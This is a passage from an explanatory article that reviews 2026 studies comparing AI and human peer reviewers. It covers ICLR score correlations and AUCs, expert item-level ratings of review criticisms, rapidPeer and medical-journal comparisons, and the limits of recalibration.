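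Errors about particular papers are harder to correct. Adding a point to every score can correct a model that is too strict, but it doesn't change how the papers rank. If the model overrates fluent papers, a conference can adjust for fluency only after someone has noticed the problem and measured it. Running the model again won't reveal the error because a stable model will repeat it, and a different model may make the same error. To find it, the conference needs judgements from specialists who know which papers are good.

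## Checking AI scores against expert judgement

A tester can find the mistakes an AI reviewer repeats on every run only by comparing its scores with something outside the model. Researchers use other reviewers' scores, the conference's decision, later citations, or expert ratings collected for the test. Low agreement may result from flaws in any of these measures as well as flaws in the AI.

### What to compare the scores with

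Human reviewers' scores are the easiest to obtain, because ICLR publishes them. Their main weakness is noise, which would limit even a perfect AI reviewer to a correlation of about 0.55 with individual human scores. Averaging several reviewers' scores reduces the noise, but the average may still contain errors the reviewers share.

The conference's decision draws on more information: several reviews, the authors' reply and an area chair's judgement. But it is only a yes or no, it depends on how many papers the conference has room for, and at NeurIPS a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. It is also a partly circular test of reviewers, because the area chair reads their scores before deciding, so a score can predict the decision just by having influenced it.

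Citations avoid this circularity to some extent, but they take years to accumulate and measure attention as much as merit. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project on whether models can pick good research, had models compare summaries of papers and predict which would gain citations faster, and the models did badly. *TastyBench* suggests that citation rate may be a flawed proxy. A model that recognised careful work but ignored fashion might also do badly on this test.

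A tester who collects expert ratings directly can choose qualified people and ask them exactly the right question, but this is expensive, and the experts may disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals. Before discussing their scores, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because a researcher had misread a proposal.

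Expert judgements also reflect personal preferences. Bao and colleagues collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists on AI-generated hypotheses based on their own recent papers. The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. An AI judge that matched these ratings perfectly would reproduce that preference.

### Human and AI scores at ICLR 2026

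*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, by Baumann and colleagues, is the largest comparison of human and AI scores. It covers all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. Pangram's detection software had labelled 15,899 of the reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. To check the software, Baumann and colleagues found 58 reviews that authors had publicly accused of being AI-written, and the software had flagged 50 of them.

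They then took the papers with at least one human review and one AI review, averaged the human and AI scores separately, and measured how well each average distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones. The human scores include those from reviews that people wrote with some help from AI. The first row below is the main result, and the second comes from an appendix.

| Reviews per paper | Papers | AUC, human scores | AUC, AI scores | AUC, all scores |
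|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of each kind | 8,015 | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
| At least two of each kind | 1,850 | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

The human scores in the first row predict the decision clearly better than the AI scores, but the comparison favours them because it averages more human scores per paper. An ICLR paper typically has four reviews. If 21% of reviews are AI-generated and fall on papers at random, a paper with both kinds has on average about 2.6 human reviews and 1.4 AI reviews. Averaging more scores reduces noise, so the human average should predict the decision better even if each human score is no better than each AI score.

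The second row largely corrects for this, because a paper with four reviews and at least two of each kind must have exactly two of each. The gap shrinks from 0.112 to 0.047, so the number of reviews probably accounts for more than half of the original difference. The remaining 0.047 is too large to be sampling error, but the 1,850 papers may differ from the others in ways that nobody has checked.

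The appendix can't correct for circularity. Area chairs made their decisions after reading these same reviews, and many can presumably recognise AI-written text. If they gave such reviews less weight, the AI scores would predict decisions less well even if they were just as accurate. The high AUC for all scores together has the same problem. It could mean that AI reviews add useful information, or only that chairs considered every review.

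It is also unclear whether a person or a model chose these scores, because the software labels only the text of a review. One reviewer may have read the paper carefully, chosen a score and asked a model to write up the reasons, while another may have given a model the PDF and copied its review and score. The 0.710 is therefore the AUC of scores attached to AI-written reviews, and may not reflect how well AI judges papers.

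### What the correlations show

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score 60 ICLR papers. The models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. Human scores on the same papers correlated at only 0.14 with each other, so by this measure an AI reviewer agreed with a person about as well as another person did.

GPT-5.1's scores correlated with human scores at 0.26, and Claude's at 0.12, which was not statistically significant. The human baseline presumably includes the reviews that people had delegated to a model, because it covers 359 pairs of reviews on 60 papers, almost all of the 360 pairs that four reviews per paper would produce.

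The 0.49 is more revealing than the 0.15. Suppose that the two models had nothing in common except what human reviewers also agree on. The attenuation formula then lets us predict how strongly the models should correlate with each other:

(0.26 × 0.12) / 0.14 ≈ 0.22

The actual correlation is more than twice as high, so the models seem to share something that the human reviewers don't. They may recognise merit that people overlook, or they may share errors (the *S* in the earlier equation). Baumann and colleagues think biases from similar training are more likely, and Mueller's finding that language models' scoring errors are unusually correlated supports this view. The sample is only 60 papers, so the size of the excess is very uncertain.

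The models were also far too lenient. GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers, even though the models had instructions to keep "incredibly high standards". GPT-5.1 was more lenient than Claude but agreed better with people about which papers were stronger. Testers should therefore measure a model's leniency separately from how well it ranks papers.

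### Closer to the consensus than a human reviewer

A study from October 2026 seems to point the other way. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared three models with human reviewers on 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted. For each paper they set one human reviewer aside and averaged the scores of the rest. They then measured how close the held-out person and the model came to that average:

alignment = 1 − |reviewer's score − average of the other human scores|

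with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882, while the held-out humans reached 0.835. On a scale ten points long, the model missed the consensus by about 1.2 points and a person by about 1.65. GPT-5.5 (0.811) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.791) did worse than people.

Scoring papers near the middle of the scale raises a reviewer's alignment, whether or not the reviewer can tell papers apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6's alignment therefore doesn't show that it is a better judge than a typical reviewer. In the invented example below, the conference accepts papers C and D.

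| | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Paper D | Average error | Alignment | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | | | |
| Reviewer who always says 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Human who errs by 2 each time | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The reviewer who always gives a 5 has higher alignment than the human, even without reading the papers. The human's errors are twice as large, but the human scores the accepted paper above the rejected one in three of the four possible pairs. If the human's errors had all lowered the scores of rejected papers and raised those of accepted papers, giving 2, 2, 8 and 8, the ranking would have been perfect, but alignment would still have been only 0.80.

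Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing. But its average score of about 4.5 is near the middle of the human scores, and its scores vary little between runs, both of which also help its alignment with human scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a similar average, but its scores varied two and a half times as much between runs, and it had the lowest alignment of the three models.

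Whether 0.71 is poor depends on what one human reviewer would score, which Macharla Vasu and colleagues do not report. The ICLR data of Baumann and colleagues allow a rough estimate. On papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the average human score correlated with the decision at 0.505. Single reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.18 across the conference, so one score alone should correlate with the decision at about

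0.505 × √((1 + 0.18) / 2) ≈ 0.39

which corresponds to an AUC of around 0.73. Claude's 0.71 is close to that, and the human figure has the benefit of circularity. ICLR's chairs read the human scores but never saw Claude's. On this evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicts decisions about as well as one human reviewer and less well than a panel. It is a respectable result, but much weaker than the alignment figures suggest.

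A conference could settle the matter by repeating the NeurIPS experiment with an AI reviewer added. It would use the AI's score, and the score of one person from the first committee, to predict the second committee's decision. The second committee would not see either score, so neither could influence its decision.

### Accepted papers and outstanding ones

In August 2026, *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* tested whether models could tell accepted papers from rejected ones and also do the harder task of picking out the best accepted papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez chose 100 ICLR 2026 papers selected for talks (orals), 100 accepted for ordinary poster sessions and 100 rejected. They matched the three groups by topic so that a model could not do well just by favouring a popular subject. They removed the decisions from the PDFs and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1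 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 review each paper once, without web search.

| Median score | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers significantly higher scores than rejected ones. None gave orals and posters significantly different scores, although the average human scores for the two clearly differed. Relative to human scores, GPT-5.4 and Claude scored only the orals too low, while Gemini scored all three groups too high. Gemini gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8, which means a good paper that should be accepted.

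We should not conclude that models cannot recognise excellent work. The conference chose its orals partly on the basis of the human scores, so those scores were bound to differ between the groups. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 also agreed least about which papers should be orals, so if a model fails to reproduce one committee's choice, a second committee would probably fail to reproduce it too.

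The test format put the models at a further disadvantage. Each model could give only six scores (0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10) and never used 0 or 10, while averages of several people's scores can take many values in between. As a result, a model often could not score an oral slightly higher than a poster. Several reviews from each model, or a finer scale, would have made the comparison fairer.

### Judges that agree with each other but not with experts

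The clearest evidence that AI judges can share a mistake comes from a related task, judging literature reviews, which are articles that summarise the research on a topic. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 researchers with experience of writing AI papers and gave them topics within their own fields. For each topic, a researcher read two anonymous drafts, written by people or by AI systems, and chose the better one on five criteria. The researchers made about 3,000 comparisons.

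Zhao, Chen and colleagues then gave 500 of the comparisons to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025. They used a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to test whether AI judges agree with each other. The table gives the share of comparisons on which two judges made the same choice. When the experts expressed no preference, the model got half a point.

| Criterion | Two experts | Two models | Model and expert |
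|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 0.833 | 0.783 | 0.586 |
| Support for claims | 0.556 | 0.747 | 0.554 |
| Structure | 0.639 | 0.747 | 0.598 |
| Research suggestions | 0.556 | 0.739 | 0.620 |
| Overall usefulness | 0.861 | 0.747 | 0.606 |

On overall usefulness, the two models agreed with each other on about three quarters of the comparisons, but the model agreed with experts on only about three fifths. The experts agreed with each other 86% of the time, so inconsistency among them doesn't explain the gap. A tester who checked only whether the models agreed would have missed the lower agreement with experts.

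For claims and research suggestions, experts agreed with each other on only 55.6% of comparisons, and the model agreed with them about as often or slightly more often. The model may well be judging badly here too, but the experts disagree too much for their judgements to show it.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues also used the choices to rank the ten sources of drafts (people and nine AI systems). Qwen and the experts disagreed mainly about the human drafts. The experts ranked these first for overall usefulness and preferred the AI draft in only 23% of decisive comparisons with a human one, while Qwen ranked the human drafts eighth. Among the nine AI systems, Qwen's order differed from the experts' only by two swapped pairs of neighbours.

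A test that used only AI-written drafts would therefore have made Qwen look like an excellent judge. Qwen made its largest error on one kind of text, and repeated it whenever that kind appeared. An AI peer reviewer might also rank most submissions sensibly but misjudge a whole class of papers, such as those with unusual structures. To find such an error, the tester needs enough papers of that class in the sample and experts who can judge them.

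This evidence comes from literature reviews rather than submissions, and both judge models are now old. But Zhao, Chen and colleagues also found a gap between uncalibrated judges and experts with GPT, Claude and Llama models, so the gap was not unique to Qwen.

### Judging ideas and proposals

Reviewers also have to decide whether a question was worth asking, which is harder to check than whether the experiments support the claims. Baig and colleagues built TASTE to measure this kind of judgement. The test consists of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Human researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences in which the researchers were strongly confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points.

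These steps raised estimated human agreement from 53% to 77%. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models at other tasks.

With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to rank the models. The human figure is also an estimate. Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers in a different discussion pair, and often no single person had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one person had scored both, agreement was 83%.

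The filtering makes the models' results more worrying, since it removed the close cases on which even experts disagree. However, Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. Conference submissions rarely answer a set question, so this weakness may matter less in peer review.

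The much larger study by Bao and colleagues also found weak agreement, though with older models. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini with web search the same rating instructions as the scientists. Each model's ratings correlated with the scientists' at 0.35 or less on every criterion, such as novelty or feasibility. The models rated most ideas in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. When the instructions encouraged extreme ratings, the standard deviation of the models' ratings rose by only 0.33 points.

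Neither study tested models on complete papers, where a model can check the methods and results as well as the idea. The poor judgement of proposals therefore doesn't contradict the better results on ICLR submissions, but it does suggest caution about using an AI reviewer's score to decide which of two sound papers is more important.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Some of these problems are easy to fix by recalibrating the AI reviewer. A tester collects papers that have human scores and fits a rule that converts the AI's scores to the human scale. GPT-5.1's average was three points above the human average, so the simplest rule would subtract three from each of its scores. Another rule could spread out the scores of a model that uses only the middle of the scale.

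Recalibration can also turn scores into probabilities. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from a model's score to the chance that ICLR accepts the paper. They assessed the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection). Lower is better, and predicting 50% for every paper gives 0.250 in this sample. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.215, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.238 and GPT-5.5 0.243. GPT-5.5 was thus only about 3% better than predicting 50% for every paper. Recalibration had put its scores on the right scale, but they contained little information about which papers ICLR would accept.

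Subtracting a constant, stretching the scale or fitting a rising curve leaves the papers in the same order, so none of these adjustments can change the AUC. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's median scores for rejected and poster papers were at least two points above the human medians. Subtracting two from each of its scores would remove most of that gap. But the 16 rejected papers it scored 8 would then have a 6, still ahead of every accepted paper it originally scored 6, which would now have a 4. These adjustments also cannot separate two papers with the same score. That requires finer scoring from the start, as when Guo asked for percentiles.

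Recalibration can even make scores look less informative. If a tester fits the straight line that best predicts human scores from a model's scores, and the two correlate at *r*, the recalibrated scores will have only *r* times the spread of the human scores. For GPT-5.1, whose correlation is 0.26, that is about a quarter of the spread. With such a weak correlation, the safest prediction for nearly every paper is close to the average, so the line pulls the scores towards it. Alignment would improve a great deal, even though the model would now score papers much like the reviewer who always gives a 5.

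A wrong ranking can improve only if the judge changes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues also call their remedy calibration, but it gives the model new information instead of adjusting its scores. Before each comparison, they showed Qwen earlier expert decisions about drafts with a similar topic or structure, along with research suggestions from human-written drafts. The correlation between Qwen's and the experts' rankings for overall usefulness rose from 0.467 to 0.792. Randomly chosen examples helped less. Qwen's worst error was underrating human drafts, so some of the gain may come simply from showing it what good human drafts contain.

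Bao and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. In pairs of ideas it had not seen in training, the biology version picked the one a scientist considered more novel 69% of the time, while the best existing models of human preferences performed close to chance. The 69% figure is higher than the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, but those reviewers had a different task, comparing whole papers by different authors.

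Training on expert ratings also passes the experts' tastes on to the model. The scientists in that study favoured ideas like their own, and a model trained on their ratings will probably learn to favour those ideas too. Zhao, Chen and colleagues warn that a judge trained on current expert preferences could favour fashionable topics and familiar styles.

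## Having experts judge individual criticisms

All these tests reduce a review to a score, a decision or a preference. Authors and editors also need the text, and two reviews with the same verdict can have very different contents. Suppose two reviewers both recommend major revision, one because the main statistical test is invalid and the other because the paper should cite three more articles. Only the first review could stop a journal from publishing a false result. Two reviewers can also find the same flaw but disagree about whether it justifies rejection.

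Specialists need to judge the criticisms in AI reviews one by one to determine whether the content is good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale for papers in the physical, biological and health sciences.

### Rating a review item by item

The unit of the test is the review item, one criticism aimed at one aspect of the paper. Kim and colleagues used this procedure:

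1. Split each review into items. Human reviewers usually number their points or start a new paragraph for each, so a person can do this by hand.
2. Give the paper and all its items to a specialist in the paper's subfield.
3. The specialist decides whether each item is correct, meaning that the problem really exists in the paper and the reviewer states it clearly.
4. If the item is correct, the specialist rates its significance. A 2 means that fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper, a 1 covers marginal points such as typos, and a 0 means the review would be better without the item.
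5. If the item gets a 1 or a 2, the specialist decides whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it, such as a quotation from the paper.

An item counts as "fully positive" if it is correct, has a significance of 2 and has enough evidence. This combined measure matters because each step covers only the items that passed the one before, so a reviewer who is usually wrong could still have a high average significance if the few correct items were important.

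Criticisms of the same paper can differ greatly. For one paper, about a faster way to simulate the motion of molecules, a human reviewer suggested comparing the method with an older, established one. An AI reviewer objected that a central calculation could fail if the molecular shapes used to train the method were too similar. As evidence, it cited a sentence from the manuscript, two lines of the authors' code and a warning from the documentation of the software library they had used. Either point could appear in a review that recommends revision, but the authors would need to do completely different work to address each one.

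### Results for 82 papers

The 82 papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. For each paper, the journal had released the human reviews and the authors had posted the version from before review, so people and models could judge the same text. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed every paper once, listing at most five items. They could open supplementary files and code. They could also search the web, except for the publishers' sites, where they might have found the published paper or its reviews.

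Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 items. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper, which gave Kim and colleagues two baselines. The percentages below are averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance of correct items (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
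| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the top-rated human, but a larger share of its items were fully positive, mostly because its correct items were more often highly significant. The rates were roughly 72% for GPT-5.2 and about 57% for the top-rated human, estimated by dividing the last column by the two other percentages. Claude and Gemini were statistically indistinguishable from the top-rated human on the combined measure, and all three models beat the lowest-rated human.

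The top-rated human is a demanding baseline, because the scientists picked the best of up to three reviewers after reading all the reviews. But the study also favoured the models, because their instructions required supporting quotations for every item, whereas the human reviewers wrote for an editor and did not know that anyone would grade their evidence. The scientists also presumably knew which reviews were AI-written, since Kim and colleagues asked them how the AI reviewers compared with the human ones. That could have biased the ratings in either direction.

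The percentages also don't show that human reviewers wrote about nine items per paper and the models only about four. The published totals work out to an average of about 5.0 fully positive items per paper for the top-rated human, 2.4 for GPT-5.2 and 2.2 for the lowest-rated human. An author with little time might prefer GPT-5.2's short list, but one willing to sort through weaker points would get about twice as many good criticisms from the top-rated human.

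This may explain why the scientists were less impressed by the models' whole reviews than by separate items. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be as good as or better than the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases. For the other two models, the share was less than a third.

The models might produce more good items if they could write longer reviews. Kim and colleagues raised the limit from five items to fifteen for a newer model, GPT-5.4. It wrote about twice as many items, and the share rated fully positive stayed at around 95%. However, an AI judge gave those ratings, and it is unclear how far we can trust such a judge.

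### How far the experts agreed

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same 908 items. The table shows how often the two raters agreed. The chance column is calculated from the published kappas. AC1, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

| Question | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the item correct? | 85.8% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
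| How significant is it? | 59.9% | 42% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 88.0% | 86% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

For the evidence question, the scientists' agreement looks almost perfect by AC1 but barely better than chance by kappa. The two statistics use the same formula but estimate chance agreement differently. If each scientist answers yes for a share *p* of the items, chance agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)² in kappa and 2*p*(1 − *p*) in AC1. The scientists found the evidence sufficient about 93% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.86 for kappa and only 0.14 for AC1. Kim and colleagues rely on AC1 because kappa can be low even when two people agree on nearly everything.

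But a tester mainly wants to know which criticisms are bad, and the scientists agreed much less about those. The published figures imply that when one scientist called an item incorrect, the other did so only about 36% of the time. When one found the evidence insufficient, the other agreed less than a fifth of the time. The high overall agreement comes mostly from items that both scientists accepted.

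The same problem affects attempts to replace the scientists with an AI judge. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with them on correctness for 87.9% of items, slightly more often than they agreed with each other, and Kim and colleagues used results like this to justify an automated benchmark. However, a judge that called every item correct would have agreed with a scientist about 89% of the time. Opus 4.7's 56.7% agreement on significance is better evidence because those ratings were less lopsided, but it only shows that the model came close to the scientists' own rather low rate of agreement.

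Specialists agreed 59.9% of the time when rating significance on three levels, so there is no single expert standard for judging an AI reviewer. A specialist's rating of one criticism is partly a personal opinion, just as a reviewer's score for a paper is. The averages are more reliable because they cover hundreds of criticisms per reviewer. Each specialist also rated all the reviews of a paper, so a strict specialist was presumably strict with people and models alike. We can therefore be fairly confident that specialists found GPT-5.2's correct criticisms more significant on average, but much less confident about whether any particular one was significant. The averages may still reflect preferences that specialists share, such as a liking for thoroughly documented points.

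The gap in correctness is less certain for GPT-5.2, where it is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). But all three models were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often than the top-rated human, so the gap is probably real.

### Claude against well-paid reviewers

In October 2026, King and Worthington obtained a far more one-sided result with a newer model. They used 124 draft papers that academics had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside specialists to review drafts before the authors send them to a journal. Ten papers had two reviews, making 134 in total. These reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their reviews high or very high.

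Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had a custom prompt and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

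GPT-5.5 chose the tuned AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, its choice depended on the order of the reviews. In each separate area, the AI review ranked higher in at least 87% of pairs. Three former journal editors, who did not know that AI had written any of the reviews, each judged ten pairs and chose the AI review in 26 of the 30.

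AI judges can favour AI-written text, so King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company. They also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The AI reviews kept their advantage after this change, and also when the two reviews were of similar length (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). GPT-5.5 had based its overall choices on the reviews alone, so in a later check it also received the manuscript. It still chose the AI review in at least 132 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

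These checks make a simple preference for AI prose an unlikely explanation. They do not rule out a preference for the kind of content AI reviews tend to contain, such as a comment on every section of the paper, because rewriting a human review changes its style but not the points it raises. The editors' choices are important evidence here because AI judges and experts can disagree. In the literature-review study by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, an AI judge ranked human drafts near the bottom while experts ranked them first.

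The editors clearly preferred the AI reviews, but with only 30 judgements, their true rate of preference could be from about 70% to 95%. That is a large majority, though lower than GPT-5.5's nearly unanimous preference. The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could tell whether a criticism was clear and looked useful, but not always whether it was correct. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that they may not have been specialists in the papers' fields. He also objects that the sample included little qualitative research and that a language model devised the areas of comparison, but he praises the study's robustness checks.

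King and Worthington assessed correctness separately by checking claims in the reviews against the manuscripts. In the matched AI reviews, 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) found an error, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews. Kim and colleagues' models were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but King and Worthington compared Claude with all the human reviewers, not just the best one for each paper. In Kim and colleagues' data, the midpoint between the top-rated and lowest-rated humans' correctness rates is 85.7%, almost the same as GPT-5.2's 86.2%.

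The two studies also defined errors differently. King and Worthington counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, while the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study could also mark an item incorrect because it was unclear. Opus 4.8 is also newer than the models in the earlier study, so some of the improvement may be real.

King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers after reading the reviews, test decisions about publication, or examine what would happen to a field if everyone relied on AI reviewers. They disclose a conflict of interest, having helped create and run rapidPeer, but their findings hardly favor a service that sells human reviews.

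### Two medical journals, two answers

Two other comparisons from 2026 used reviews that people had written for medical journals. In the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared human reviews with ChatGPT's for 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. They found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points, and concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context.

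Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, found the opposite at a cardiology journal. They took 40 manuscripts, half of which the journal had accepted, and generated 41 reviews with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in "deep research" mode. Two investigators reformatted these and 77 human reviews to remove signs of AI writing, such as rigid headings and long numbered lists. Two experienced editors then scored every review from 0 to 2 in seven areas without knowing who or what had written it.

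The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues report significantly higher scores for AI in five areas: focus, balance, suggestions, precision and conclusiveness. In their results, a sixth area, understanding of the manuscript, also passes the usual significance threshold. Only politeness showed no clear difference. Zancanaro and colleagues did not measure how well the two editors agreed, a serious gap given how often Kim and colleagues' scientists disagreed.

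### Why the studies disagree

The choice of model may explain part of the conflict. "ChatGPT" can mean any of several models of very different ability, and deep research mode lets a model search for and compare sources before it answers. But weaker models have also beaten human reviewers at a medical journal. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, reports preliminary results from five submissions to *The BMJ*. It tested five models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. An editor gave the AI reviews an average of 4.1 out of 5 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, compared with 2.7 for the human reviews. The sample is tiny, but older models clearly don't all produce the result reported in *BMJ Open*. A difference in field can't explain the conflict either, since all three studies come from medical journals.

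The difference probably comes mainly from what the judges measured. The cardiology editors scored qualities such as balance and a clear recommendation. A fluent, well-organised review can get full marks for these even if it makes only a few standard points. The *BMJ Open* comparison concerned how detailed and varied the points were, so both results could be true of the same reviews. Kim and colleagues' data show a similar contrast. GPT-5.2 had a higher share of good items than the top-rated human but fewer good items in total.

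An AI judge does not always favour AI reviewers either. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to help assess five specialised AI reviewing systems on 600 machine-learning papers. Some systems beat human reviewers on particular measures, such as the share of critical flaws found, but none matched them on every measure. The model picked out separate claims, evidence and flaws, from which the scores were calculated, rather than giving an overall preference. Because the reviewing systems also differed from King and Worthington's, we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the method of judging.

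Tools helped the models in Kim and colleagues' study. The scientists praised the models 28 times for inspecting the authors' code, which a model that sees only the manuscript can't do. One scientist admitted to rarely checking code because it takes too long. But Claude's matched reviews for King and Worthington had a low error rate without tools, so tools seem to matter more for some kinds of criticism than for others.

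Web access can also make a test too easy. All 40 cardiology manuscripts were eventually published, including those the journal had rejected. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Zancanaro and colleagues do not describe blocking the published versions, so a model in deep research mode may have found a revised paper and seen what its authors had changed.

The instructions given to reviewers also affect what a comparison measures. rapidPeer asks its reviewers to be comprehensive and to help authors revise, and a model can do this consistently on every page. Kim and colleagues asked for at most five well-supported items, which favours careful selection. Journal reviewers often write mainly to advise the editor. If judges reward comprehensive advice to authors, a short report that correctly identifies one fatal flaw may be rated below a long list of sensible suggestions.

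A judge's field may still matter in narrower ways. Specialists in Kim and colleagues' study often objected that the models did not know a subfield's norms, and former editors from other fields would be less likely to notice this. In the strongest test, subfield specialists and general editors would rate the same AI and human reviews of the same papers, both item by item and as a whole.

### Good criticism and good decisions

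Most of this evidence concerns whether a review would help authors. Kim and colleagues define a significant criticism as one that would meaningfully improve the paper if addressed. Nature-family journals eventually published all 82 papers, so the problems behind even the best criticisms either weren't serious enough to prevent publication or could be fixed. rapidPeer likewise tells reviewers not to focus on whether a draft suits a particular journal.

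Authors can benefit from a review that is only partly right. If four of its ten criticisms are mistaken or trivial, they can ignore those and use the other six. An editor has to decide whether the six real problems outweigh the paper's contribution, whether the authors can fix them, and whether the result would interest readers more than competing papers. The editor can't settle those questions with a longer list of real weaknesses, and such a list can make a model reject almost everything, as Guo's experiment showed.

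The cardiology study measured both the quality of the reviews and how often they matched the journal's decisions. The AI reviews scored higher on quality but matched the decisions no more often than the human reviews did. When any recommendation other than rejection was counted as support for publication, the AI reviews matched the journal's decision on 67.5% of papers, and the majority of human reviewers matched it on 71.9%. The editors had read the human reviewers' reports before deciding. A coin toss would have matched on 50%. Zancanaro and colleagues conclude that AI is "non-inferior" on this measure, but with 40 papers, the difference is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

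The AI reviews also gave editors little help in choosing among the better papers. All 41 recommended major revision or rejection, while nine of the 77 human reviews recommended acceptance or minor revision. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* found that models at ophthalmology journals tended to avoid clear acceptance or rejection and instead recommended acceptance with revisions. That may be sensible advice to authors, since most papers can be improved, but it doesn't help a journal with limited room decide which papers to publish.

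Turner argues that AI reviewers may now be good enough to help authors improve their papers, but that an accountable person should decide whether a sound paper is important enough to publish. The evidence on publication decisions is too limited to show that people make that choice better, but it does show that winning a comparison of reviews does little to qualify a reviewer to make it. The 20 manuscripts that the cardiology journal rejected were all eventually published, so its decisions presumably reflected what it wanted to print as well as what was wrong with the papers.

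## What several AI reviewers add and what uniform verdicts cost

An editor who is unsure about a paper often asks for another review. Finding another human reviewer can take weeks, but an AI review takes minutes and costs very little, so a journal could easily commission dozens. The extra reviews improve its decisions less if the reviewers make the same mistakes.

### A worked example of a panel

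In the earlier equation, a score is the sum of quality *Q*, shared error *S* and independent error *E*. If an editor averages *n* reviews of one kind, the average correlates with quality at

√(variance of *Q* / (variance of *Q* + variance of *S* + variance of *E* / *n*))

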